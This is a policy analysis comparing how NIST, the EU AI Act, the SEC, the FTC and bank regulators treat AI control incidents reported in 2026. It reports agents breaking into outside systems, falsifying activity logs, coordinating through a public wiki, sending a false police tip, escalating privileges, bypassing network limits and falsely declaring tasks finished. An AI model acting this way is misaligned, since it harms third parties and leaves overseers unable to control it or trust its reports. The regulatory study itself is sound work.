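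Under the guidance, a developer should cancel any stolen passwords and keys that it controls. The victim has to find and cancel the rest, perhaps months after the event. The author therefore advises companies to make sure developers can find the right contact, and to report the event themselves as an intrusion. He also wants companies to keep and publish their own evidence, because a developer can see what its agent tried to do but may not see what happened in the victim's system.

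The agencies told developers to notify victims and share timelines and transcripts with them, which is more than California's law requires. But developers and evaluators probably had more influence on the text. A group within NIST's AI consortium that works on the control and monitoring of agents gave feedback on it. Nobody appears to have given feedback on behalf of the people who run tip lines and handle visa forms.

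#### Reports as evidence against the reporter

Candid reports create legal risk for the company that writes them, and the guidance increases that risk. Under the guidance, a developer should preserve detailed logs, reconstruct what its agent did, write an account of what went wrong, and then share timelines and transcripts with affected parties, who are also the people most likely to sue. The National Law Review notes that the guidance does not address legal privilege, the rule that keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court. It suggests that companies have lawyers direct the investigations where appropriate.

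That advice is sensible for a company but may be bad for everyone else. An investigation designed to stay privileged will tend to produce a short report for NIST and a longer one that only the lawyers see. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar conflict by giving people who report in good faith some protection from penalties. According to Hoefer, research by GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends finding ways to encourage early and candid reporting, including of near-misses.

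The Force has sharpened the conflict. Its statement required companies to report incidents and cooperate with law enforcement as parts of the same process, and one of its leaders runs the FTC, which can sue them. A developer deciding how much to reveal would want to know whether engineers will use its report to prevent the next incident or lawyers will use it to punish this one. Michael's process will need to make that clear. It could reserve penalties for companies that conceal or lie about an incident, and limit the use of a prompt and truthful report against the company that made it.

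### NIST's wider revision

The October document deals mainly with training and testing, although companies that deploy agents can also apply its practices. NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, is for response teams in every kind of organisation, but it deals with cybersecurity incidents. NIST first published it in 2004 and last revised it in 2025, according to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides from the May workshop. An attack on an AI system fits the working definition NIST shares with CISA. But when a model files visa applications on its own initiative, nobody is attacking it, so a response team following the guide might find nothing in it that covers the case.

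The second part that NIST is considering for its revised guide, on misuse and malfunction, could fill that gap. The agency published its plans in November in a report on the workshop, which drew more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants wanted common formats for recording and reporting incidents, and clearer contracts about when a supplier must notify its customers. A shared format would help an agency compare a report from Anthropic with one from OpenAI, which is difficult when each company chooses its own categories.

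Investigators also need good records from the time of an incident. They cannot rely on reproducing it later, because a model may behave differently under the same conditions. But those records may contain private or commercially sensitive material, as MeriTalk noted, and keeping everything creates other risks. NIST intends to examine how organisations should log what their AI systems do and share technical evidence. It also intends to set up a permanent group to exchange lessons from incidents, but has not set deadlines for any of this work.

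## Serious incident reports under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable new models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those developers. The Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce that duty with fines a year later, according to Arab48 (2026). In December 2026, American officials were still designing a federal reporting process.

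### Which models and which events

The duty covers general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* describes these as models capable enough to create risks of large-scale harm, such as biological or nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, or AI acting outside human control. The current Act, set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power but has equivalent capabilities or impact. Releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer.

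Article 55 requires providers of these models to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Providers must report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Article 55 does not set a deadline in days.

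Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is broader than the American states' "critical safety incident", because serious harm to one person's health is enough, even if the AI system caused it indirectly. But it still depends on harm, so it excludes an agent that crosses its limits without hurting anyone and, on a plain reading, a break-in that does little damage. A developer whose model had entered another company's servers would have to decide whether the intrusion seriously harmed property, or exposed personal data and so infringed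 a fundamental right. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an event must be.

### The separate duty for high-risk systems

The duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 is separate from the one in Article 55. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, regardless of how much computing power went into the underlying model. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it as an early warning system for market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product safety rules. Article 73 sets its own deadlines, such as ten days for a death, and lets a provider send an incomplete first report, according to Hannes Snellman's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing, market surveillance*. The national authority must then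 take appropriate measures within seven days, whereas Article 55 sets no such deadline for the AI Office.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It left the reporting duty in Article 55 as it was, but changed who receives some of the reports on high-risk systems. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it now generally reports to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the national authority. A frontier developer may therefore have to report to the AI Office under both Article 55 and the rules on high-risk systems.

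The Commission proposed a single entry point for cyber reports in a separate package on data and cybersecurity law, but the amended reporting articles do not create one. Under the AI Act alone, a developer that suffers a data breach still has to work out which other authorities to tell.

### The Code of Practice and its time limits

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains the missing deadlines. It is a chapter of a voluntary code, drafted by independent experts, that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. The chapter's ninth commitment sets a deadline for the first report on each class of event.

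| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within | Named in Article 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the removal of model weights | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

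The time limits run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, "save in exceptional circumstances". They also apply if the developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the event. OpenAI spent 30 days validating its findings before it emailed Services Australia about the Medicare portal. If the portal had belonged to an EU country and the break-in had counted as a serious breach, OpenAI would have had five days under the Code to report it.

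The first report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, and the evidence of the model's involvement. It must also describe the developer's response and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. If the developer lacks some of this information, it must say so in the report. The root cause analysis and any related patterns, including data on near-misses, can come in a later report.

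The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. It must keep its records for at least five years. California's law does not require updates.

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm network act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the form has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which is odd because the system has three stages. The Commission also said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should reassure developers a little, but it is not a safe harbour, and act legal doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

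Developers that sign the Code must also look for incidents outside their own logs, in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. The reporting commitment does not require them to notify the victim, so a developer could meet every deadline in the table while the organisation whose systems its model had entered remained unaware of the incident.

Signatories do not have to report near-misses separately, but the AI Office may learn of them through the "Model Report" that each signatory gives it to explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable. If a near-miss materially undermines that explanation, the signatory must update the report within a reasonable time and share it with the Office within five business days of approving the update.

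#### Signatories and everyone else

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that doesn't sign has the same duty under Article 55, but must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". For example, it could propose its own deadlines and argue that they involve no undue delay. The Act also lets developers rely on a harmonised European standard once one exists.

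### An invented case: somebody copies the weights

Suppose a signatory discovers on 1 March that somebody has copied a model's weights from its servers. Nobody has been hurt, and every service is still running. The Code expressly lists the removal of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, so the five-day limit applies:

- The first report is due by 6 March.
- If the company files it that day and is still investigating, an update is due by 3 April.
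- If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June.

It is hard to say when such a theft is resolved, because the company can fix the weakness in its defences but cannot get the copy back. A cautious company might keep sending updates for as long as the thief could use the model. If the thief used it to cause irreversible damage to a power station, the company would have to report that within two days of learning of the model's involvement.

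It is less clear whether the Act itself requires any of these reports. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail wherever the two conflict, and Article 3 does not mention cybersecurity breaches or weights. The best argument for a duty to report is that stealing weights is serious harm to property because they are so valuable. A company that had not signed the Code could reply that it still has its weights and that nobody has been harmed yet. If it lost that argument, it would have to report the theft "without undue delay", with no fixed deadline. Under the American state laws, it would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury.

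### Whether the Act covers tests

Most of the 2026 incidents happened in tests, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI planned a contained test, but its agents ended up on Hugging Face's live systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which summarises a report by the broadcaster Euronews, says experts considered the Act inapplicable to such incidents. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act could apply if a model broke out of its test environment and this affected the EU market.

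The official's reading fits the law's purpose better, because a developer may be least sure of a model's behaviour before release. But it goes beyond the plain meaning of the text, since a company that believes its test is sealed off is not running a real-world test. The exclusion is also weaker for models already on sale, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

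Despite the exclusion, the Code's signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

### What the AI Office can demand

Only the Commission can enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers, and it acts through the AI Office. Under Article 91, it can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. A panel of 60 scientific experts can also prompt the Office to act by alerting it to a dangerous model.

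Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The 3 per cent limit therefore applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. The maximum of €35 million or 7 per cent that some press accounts mention is for prohibited uses of AI. An incomplete or misleading answer to an information request can also bring a fine. Greg Casar and his colleagues in Congress could not fine Anthropic when they found its answers incomplete.

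Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until its owner could prove compliance might hurt more than a fine.

The July amendments gave the AI Office power to inspect premises and order companies to preserve documents. Those powers are for supervising AI systems, including many that a developer builds on its own model. They do not directly enforce the model provider's duty to report under Article 55.

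Engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a developer can alert the Office through an anonymous whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on a developer's model can also complain that the developer has broken Article 55. The general public complaints tool does not cover that article, so an organisation that a model had attacked could not use it to complain that the developer had not reported the incident.

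The Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, in one set the Office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The Commission did not name the recipients. Another set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. Some news reports merged the two sets, giving the impression that the Commission had questioned more than 30 companies about safety.

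### What developers reported in 2026

On 31 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their July incidents before telling the public. The officials added that they might follow up "more formally". A month later, American legislators were still asking which authorities the companies had informed.

OpenAI also filed a formal incident report. On 7 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that the Commission had received it and was examining it, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). He declined to say when it arrived. The newspaper connected the report with the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. Eleven days later, however, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki. The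 most likely explanation is that Regnier meant the Hugging Face report when journalists asked him about the wiki.

OpenAI did not formally report a third case either. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company.

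Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading the duty narrowly. That reading may be lawful, because neither the wiki nor RubyGems suffered obvious harm of the kind Article 3 lists. The developer decides first what qualifies, as in California, but the AI Office can demand information about an event the developer left out.

Euronews reported that it was doing so by October. According to Hardwareluxx, the Commission considered the information OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and wanted details from both. The subjects closely match those of the August safety requests, so these may be the same letters. Constantin (2026) called this an investigation in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, but the Commission had not announced any finding that either company broke the Act.

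### Confidentiality and sharing abroad

Neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have published the Hugging Face report, so outsiders cannot compare it with the company's public account. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests. They may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article does not stop them from exchanging information or issuing warnings.

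Article 78(5) also lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with regulators outside the EU. The sharing must be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements, and an arrangement with the other country must already guarantee adequate confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision, because the AI Office may receive reports from American companies that no American agency has seen. NIST's AI centre might not qualify as a recipient, because the provision refers to "regulatory authorities" and the centre works with developers through voluntary agreements.

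## What developers must tell investors, the securities regulator and the consumer regulator

A report to the EU's AI Office stays confidential, but most filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) become public immediately. The SEC requires companies that sell securities to the public to disclose what investors need to know. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand internal documents that companies would not include in a filing.

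Several frontier developers had no duty to report incidents to the SEC when most of the 2026 incidents happened. OpenAI is still private. Sam Altman said it had delayed its share offering to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic's registration with the SEC took effect on 18 November, the day before its shares were due to start trading (Anthropic, 2026). SpaceX, which also develops AI models, listed in June. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet were already listed by then.

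### The four-day rule

In July 2023 the SEC adopted its rule on cybersecurity incidents, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form companies use to report major events between quarterly reports. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. It must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and any material impact on the company that has occurred or is reasonably likely. It may omit technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response. If it does not yet know something the form requires, it must say so and file an amendment within four business days of finding out.

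The four-day deadline starts when a company decides that an intrusion is material, because it seldom knows at first whether the intrusion matters to investors. To stop companies from postponing that decision, the SEC requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. Its example of unreasonable delay is a board committee deliberately putting off its meeting. But an outsider can rarely tell whether a company that took three weeks to decide was investigating or stalling.

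The Attorney General can delay a filing by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and a second adds up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a third can add 60 days, but only for national security. AT&T received two delays in 2024, after hackers copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. It learned of the theft on 19 April and told investors on 12 July, 84 days later.

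The SEC included a limited safe harbour, so a missed deadline does not by itself amount to securities fraud. A misleading filing still can.

Item 1.05 appears to stand as the SEC adopted it, but in May 2025 five banking and securities trade groups petitioned the SEC to repeal it. They argued that early publicity interferes with confidential reports to the authorities and gives extortionists another threat to make. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind its detailed climate disclosure rules in full. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026) describes this as part of a broader shift towards general principles. The proposal does not repeal the cybersecurity rule, but it suggests that the SEC is sympathetic to the petition.

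### Microsoft's filings of 2024

Microsoft was one of the first companies to use the new form. On 12 January 2024 it detected that a group linked to a foreign state had been reading some of its corporate email since late November. It filed on 19 January, which was four business days later because the Monday in between was a public holiday.

In that filing, Microsoft wrote that the group had taken information from a very small percentage of employee email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. Microsoft said it had removed the group's access around 13 January and was working with law enforcement. It also said that the incident had not materially affected its operations, and that it had not yet determined whether its finances were likely to suffer. In a blog post the same day, Microsoft identified the group as Midnight Blizzard, which the US government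 attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Seven weeks later, on 8 March, Microsoft filed an amendment saying that the group had used the stolen information to get into, or try to get into, some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft said the attack was continuing and further unauthorised access might follow. It still reported no material impact on its operations.

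The first filing was prompt and, as far as anyone knows, honest, but someone who read only that filing would have thought the intruders were gone. Anthropic's account of its testing incidents changed similarly between July and September 2026.

Federal agencies needed the details more than investors did. In April 2024 CISA announced that the stolen emails included correspondence between Microsoft and federal agencies, and ordered agencies to reset any exposed passwords and keys. Agencies could not have known they had to do this from Microsoft's January filing.

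Microsoft had filed under Item 1.05 without determining that the incident was material, and other companies did the same. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then the head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to report such incidents under Item 8.01, which covers voluntary disclosures. The text of the rule did not change, but investors could then assume that an Item 1.05 filing concerned a serious incident.

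### When the company's own model is the intruder

The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" a company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. If a developer's own agent breaks into someone else's systems, the intrusion meets only the first half of this definition, because it is conducted through the developer's systems but doesn't jeopardise them.

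Hoefer notes that in a control incident the AI system is the cause, not the target. The SEC wrote its 2023 rule for incidents in which a system is the target.

When the SEC adopted the definition, it explained that an incident can qualify without a hacker, for instance if a company accidentally exposes its customers' data. But the incident must put the company's own systems at risk. On this reading, if OpenAI had been listed, it would not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under Item 1.05, though it would have had to consider the agents' falsified activity logs, because those were its own records. If Hugging Face had been listed, it would have had to consider a filing of its own.

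Other events fit the definition more easily. It would probably cover the unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model through a vendor in April 2026, because "information systems" include those a company uses but does not own. Theft of a model's weights is an even clearer case. Anthropic would now have to tell investors within four business days of deciding that such a theft was material, even if nobody was hurt.

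The materiality test would still exclude many incidents. Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May. Even if the definition had covered those break-ins, Alphabet might not have had to disclose them, because their direct cost would have been tiny compared with its annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars. A small developer might have to disclose the same event. The SEC also lets companies consider harm to reputation and the chance of lawsuits or investigations, so an incident can become material because of how others react to it.

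### Risk factors, lawsuits and half-truths

Companies have other disclosure duties that apply regardless of whose computers were at risk. In a prospectus or annual report, a company must describe the material factors that make its shares risky, and it must update these "risk factors" in quarterly reports if they change materially. It must also disclose material lawsuits, including any that it knows a government authority is planning. OpenAI would therefore have to disclose California's suit over the Hugging Face breach if the company were listed and the case were material. An investigation alone does not always trigger this duty, though companies often mention investigations among their risks.

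The anti-fraud rules apply to anything a company chooses to say. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, but that half-truths can. The classic half-truth is a warning that something might happen when it already has. In October 2024 Unisys, an IT company, paid $4 million to settle SEC charges that it had described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions.

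Alphabet paid far more over a similar omission. In 2018 Google discovered a flaw that had exposed private data from its Google+ social network, and did not announce it for months. During that time Alphabet told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Shareholders sued, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024, although nobody had shown that a criminal had exploited the flaw. The case is a warning to any listed developer that finds an embarrassing intrusion in its test records and thinks it did little harm.

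Shareholders may have to do most of the enforcing. In November 2025 the SEC dropped its prominent case against the software company SolarWinds over cybersecurity disclosures.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company registers its first public sale of shares on Form S-1, which contains its prospectus. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft to the SEC in June 2026, before it knew of the incidents it announced that summer. It published the form on 26 October. The risk section was longer than in a confidential version that Reuters had seen, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

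#### The incidents

Anthropic described how four of its models had got into outside systems during hacking tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. In the case it described most fully, an early version of a model was given an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to become an administrator of an outside system. The model then collected more credentials, changed settings and reached one person's personal data. Anthropic wrote that it had notified all the affected parties and had found no evidence that the models coordinated or tried to evade human oversight. It had suspended some hacking tests and paused riskier training environments.

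Anthropic had published three of these incidents in July and the fourth in September, so the Reuters story in NDTV is wrong to call them "previously undisclosed". Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training a new model for a month to protect it against theft. The story's headline could mislead readers into thinking that the incidents caused this halt, but the two appear separately in the prospectus, on pages 48 and 52, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*.

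According to accounts of page 48 of the prospectus, the cause was the open internet connection in the test environment. In its September assessment, Anthropic had also blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. However, Diario Popular reports that Anthropic acknowledged such behaviour elsewhere in the prospectus, where it said that its own and other companies' models had bypassed network restrictions, given themselves permissions and declared tasks finished without checking the results.

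Anthropic also included the espionage campaign of September 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The company avoided Unisys's mistake by naming actual cases as well as possible ones.

#### Attacks, insurance and investigations

Anthropic warned that hackers or insiders might steal its models or its users' data. It mentioned people who might get hired under a false identity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also doubted whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is useful for authorities as well as investors to know, because if a company cannot insure against a disaster, the victims or taxpayers may have to pay for it.

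Anthropic's prospectus was unusually specific about its relations with the government. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two models, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers until the department relented. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* took these details from a draft of the prospectus. Government contracts brought in less than 1 per cent of revenue, so Anthropic was mainly worried that official hostility would deter its commercial customers.

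Anthropic also listed investigations and selective enforcement among the political risks, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. It warned that the FTC's inquiry might bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. Investors read about the inquiry in a public document, although the FTC itself had released few details.

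#### Comparison with SpaceX

Risk factors filled 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's document, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus. That is about 28 per cent of the pages for Anthropic and at most 15 per cent for SpaceX. SpaceX warned investors only that it could lose government business if its relations with US agencies worsened, whereas Anthropic expected the damage to spread to customers and partners.

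Length is a poor measure of candour, though. SpaceX sold its shares in June, before the summer's disclosures, and has a large rocket business unrelated to rogue agents. Lawyers also write long lists of risks to protect a company from lawsuits. The blogger thezvi read Anthropic's filing closely and, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, said the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He thought it treated the problem of controlling its models as mundane to sound like a normal company.

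The incidents do not seem to have put investors off. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the initial range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The incidents may still have been material, since investors were weighing them against very fast growth. But the sale suggests that investors will not punish a developer much for break-ins that cost it little, and that authorities should not count on them to do so.

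The SEC's decision to let the offering go ahead does not mean that it judged the models safe or the disclosures true. Its staff review a prospectus for gaps and send the company written comments. The SEC normally publishes these letters no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which in this case means mid-December at the earliest. The letters may show whether the staff asked about the incidents.

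### The FTC's demands

The FTC started its inquiry in the summer of 2026 and made it public on 30 September. A senior official told Reuters that it covered the whole industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and their outside reviewer, METR. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) repeats Reuters' description of the inquiry as the first official US enforcement action over uncontrolled agents. It may be the first federal action, but Alabama's attorney general had already announced a subpoena to OpenAI in August.

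On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the FTC did not confirm whether OpenAI's executives were among them.

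#### The legal power

These were civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena that the FTC can issue without a judge's approval. They can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. A company can petition the FTC to narrow a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

In January 2024, the FTC ordered both companies, along with Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, to provide information about investment deals within 45 days. It used a different power then, Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. Axios' *FTC opens inquiry into Big Tech AI investments* (2024) explains that this section allows studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. The 2026 demands are part of an investigation that could end in a lawsuit.

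The FTC cannot compel Anthropic and OpenAI to testify before Congress, although CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* suggests it could. Executives would answer the FTC's own staff, normally in private. The agency keeps the material confidential, but it cannot refuse a congressional committee's request for it on those grounds. A committee chair might therefore obtain records that Greg Casar and his colleagues failed to get by letter.

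#### Whether this is consumer protection

The FTC has no general rule requiring developers to report incidents. To act against a company, it must show that the company deceived consumers, or treated them unfairly by causing substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. Hugging Face and the State Department were not consumers in any ordinary sense, and most people who use Claude or ChatGPT lost nothing when a test went wrong.

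Deception is probably easier to argue than unfairness, which may be why the FTC asked for marketing materials. If a company advertised its testing as secure while its staff knew of repeated escapes, the FTC could compare the advertising with what staff knew. The FTC might be able to argue unfairness where a model reached personal data, as in the case Anthropic described to investors. The FTC has long sued companies that failed to take reasonable care of consumers' information, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. However, most of those companies had collected the information themselves.

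Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, told Reuters in September that the logs showed systems following the instructions they had been given rather than acting on their own. He suggested that developers who gave such instructions should be liable for the harm. That is a sensible basis for holding a company responsible. But the federal guidance published a month later uses the word "uninstructed", so if Ferguson is right about the logs, some of the best-known cases of 2026 might not count as control incidents.

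OpenAI responded that safety remained a priority and that it would work constructively with the FTC. Anthropic did not reply to questions from Ars Technica about the subpoenas. Infobae reported that Anthropic said in its prospectus it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. By 4 November, the FTC had not announced a lawsuit against either company. Even if it wins a lawsuit, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It typically obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

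### Volunteered, filed and compelled

Anthropic has now had to account for its testing incidents in three ways within four months.

| | Public reports, July and September | Form S-1, October | FTC demands, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the subjects? | Anthropic | Anthropic, within the SEC's rules | The FTC |
| What prompted it? | OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face breach | The sale of shares | An investigation |
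| Can the public read it? | Yes | Yes | No, unless it comes out in court or through Congress |
| What if it is false? | Embarrassment, and possibly a claim of deception | Buyers can sue the company without proving intent | Prosecution, if the falsehood was deliberate |

The voluntary reports were the most useful to engineers, because they included experiments on why the models had kept going. They were also the least reliable at first, as Anthropic's corrections showed. The prospectus had less about the models and more about delays, costs and legal trouble. Anthropic had good reason to make the prospectus accurate, but only about what a reasonable investor would want to know.

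Authorities can compel a company to provide information it left out of both, such as a full count of incidents or the date a manager first saw a warning. This is slow and does not always work, as California's attorney general complained about his subpoenas to OpenAI.

The FTC's interest in METR may also make Anthropic's employees less frank in METR's interviews, if they think the notes could end up with a regulator. The FTC could reduce this risk by asking the companies for their original records first and going to the outside researchers only for what it cannot get elsewhere.

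Now that Anthropic is listed, its lawyers will probably want to check how each public incident report might affect the share price, which could slow publication. They have less reason to delay a private warning. Regulation FD, the SEC's rule against selective disclosure, restricts what a company tells shareholders and market professionals before everyone else, but does not stop a developer from telephoning a hacked organisation or a government agency on the day it finds the intrusion.

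## How banks report cyber incidents to their supervisors

When a cyber incident seriously disrupts an American bank, the bank must tell its federal regulator within 36 hours of recognising how serious it is, and the public may never hear about it. New York and the EU ask for more detail over a longer period. Some of these rules also apply to companies that sell technology to banks, which can include AI developers.

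### The American 36-hour rule

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) divide the federal supervision of American banks. Since May 2022, banks have had to follow a joint rule on reporting computer-security incidents, which the agencies explained in *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021).

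A bank must report an incident that has done actual harm to a computer system or the information in it, if the incident has also materially disrupted one of the following or is reasonably likely to:

- the bank's ordinary operations, or its service to a material portion of its customers
- a line of business whose failure would cost the bank a material amount of revenue, profit or value
- operations whose failure would threaten the financial stability of the United States

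The cause does not matter. A failed software upgrade that locks customers out counts as much as a ransomware attack.

The agencies first proposed a wider definition that would have counted any violation of a bank's own security policies as a computer-security incident, but banks objected that such violations would rarely be serious enough to need prompt notice. That is probably true of banks, but the final rule, if copied word for word for AI developers, would miss many control incidents. The rule also excludes near-misses that cause no actual harm.

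The 36 hours start when the bank determines that the incident meets the test. The agencies expect the bank to take "a reasonable amount of time" to determine this after somebody first notices a problem. Some banks and trade groups wanted 48 or 72 hours instead, and one asked for at least five business days for banks with under $20 billion in assets.

The agencies kept the deadline at 36 hours because the notice takes little work. The bank only has to say by email or telephone that a reportable incident has occurred, with no form to fill in. The agencies estimated that each notice would cost no more than $600 even if staff time cost $200 an hour, which implies about three hours' work. They also do not generally expect to take action against a bank that reports by mistake, and the bank can correct its notice later.

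A regulator can use such a short message to find out whether other banks have the same problem and warn them, or to arrange technical help through the Treasury. It can also prepare for a run on the bank in case customers who cannot reach their money lose confidence. The agencies expected about 150 notices a year from roughly 5,000 deposit-taking institutions and their holding companies, few enough for someone to read them all.

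The agencies' confidentiality rules cover these notices, but the agencies must still consider each freedom-of-information request individually. Two of the three agencies, the FDIC and the OCC, have proposed changes to those rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*. The changes would make the agencies' rules more similar but leave material differences.

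### New York's 72 hours

New York's Department of Financial Services regulates banks, insurers and other financial companies that hold a state licence. These companies must notify the department within 72 hours of determining that they, an affiliate or an outside supplier have had a cybersecurity incident, according to the copy of the rule in myctrl.tools' *500.17(a)(1)*. A breach at an AI developer could therefore require a financial company it supplies to report the incident.

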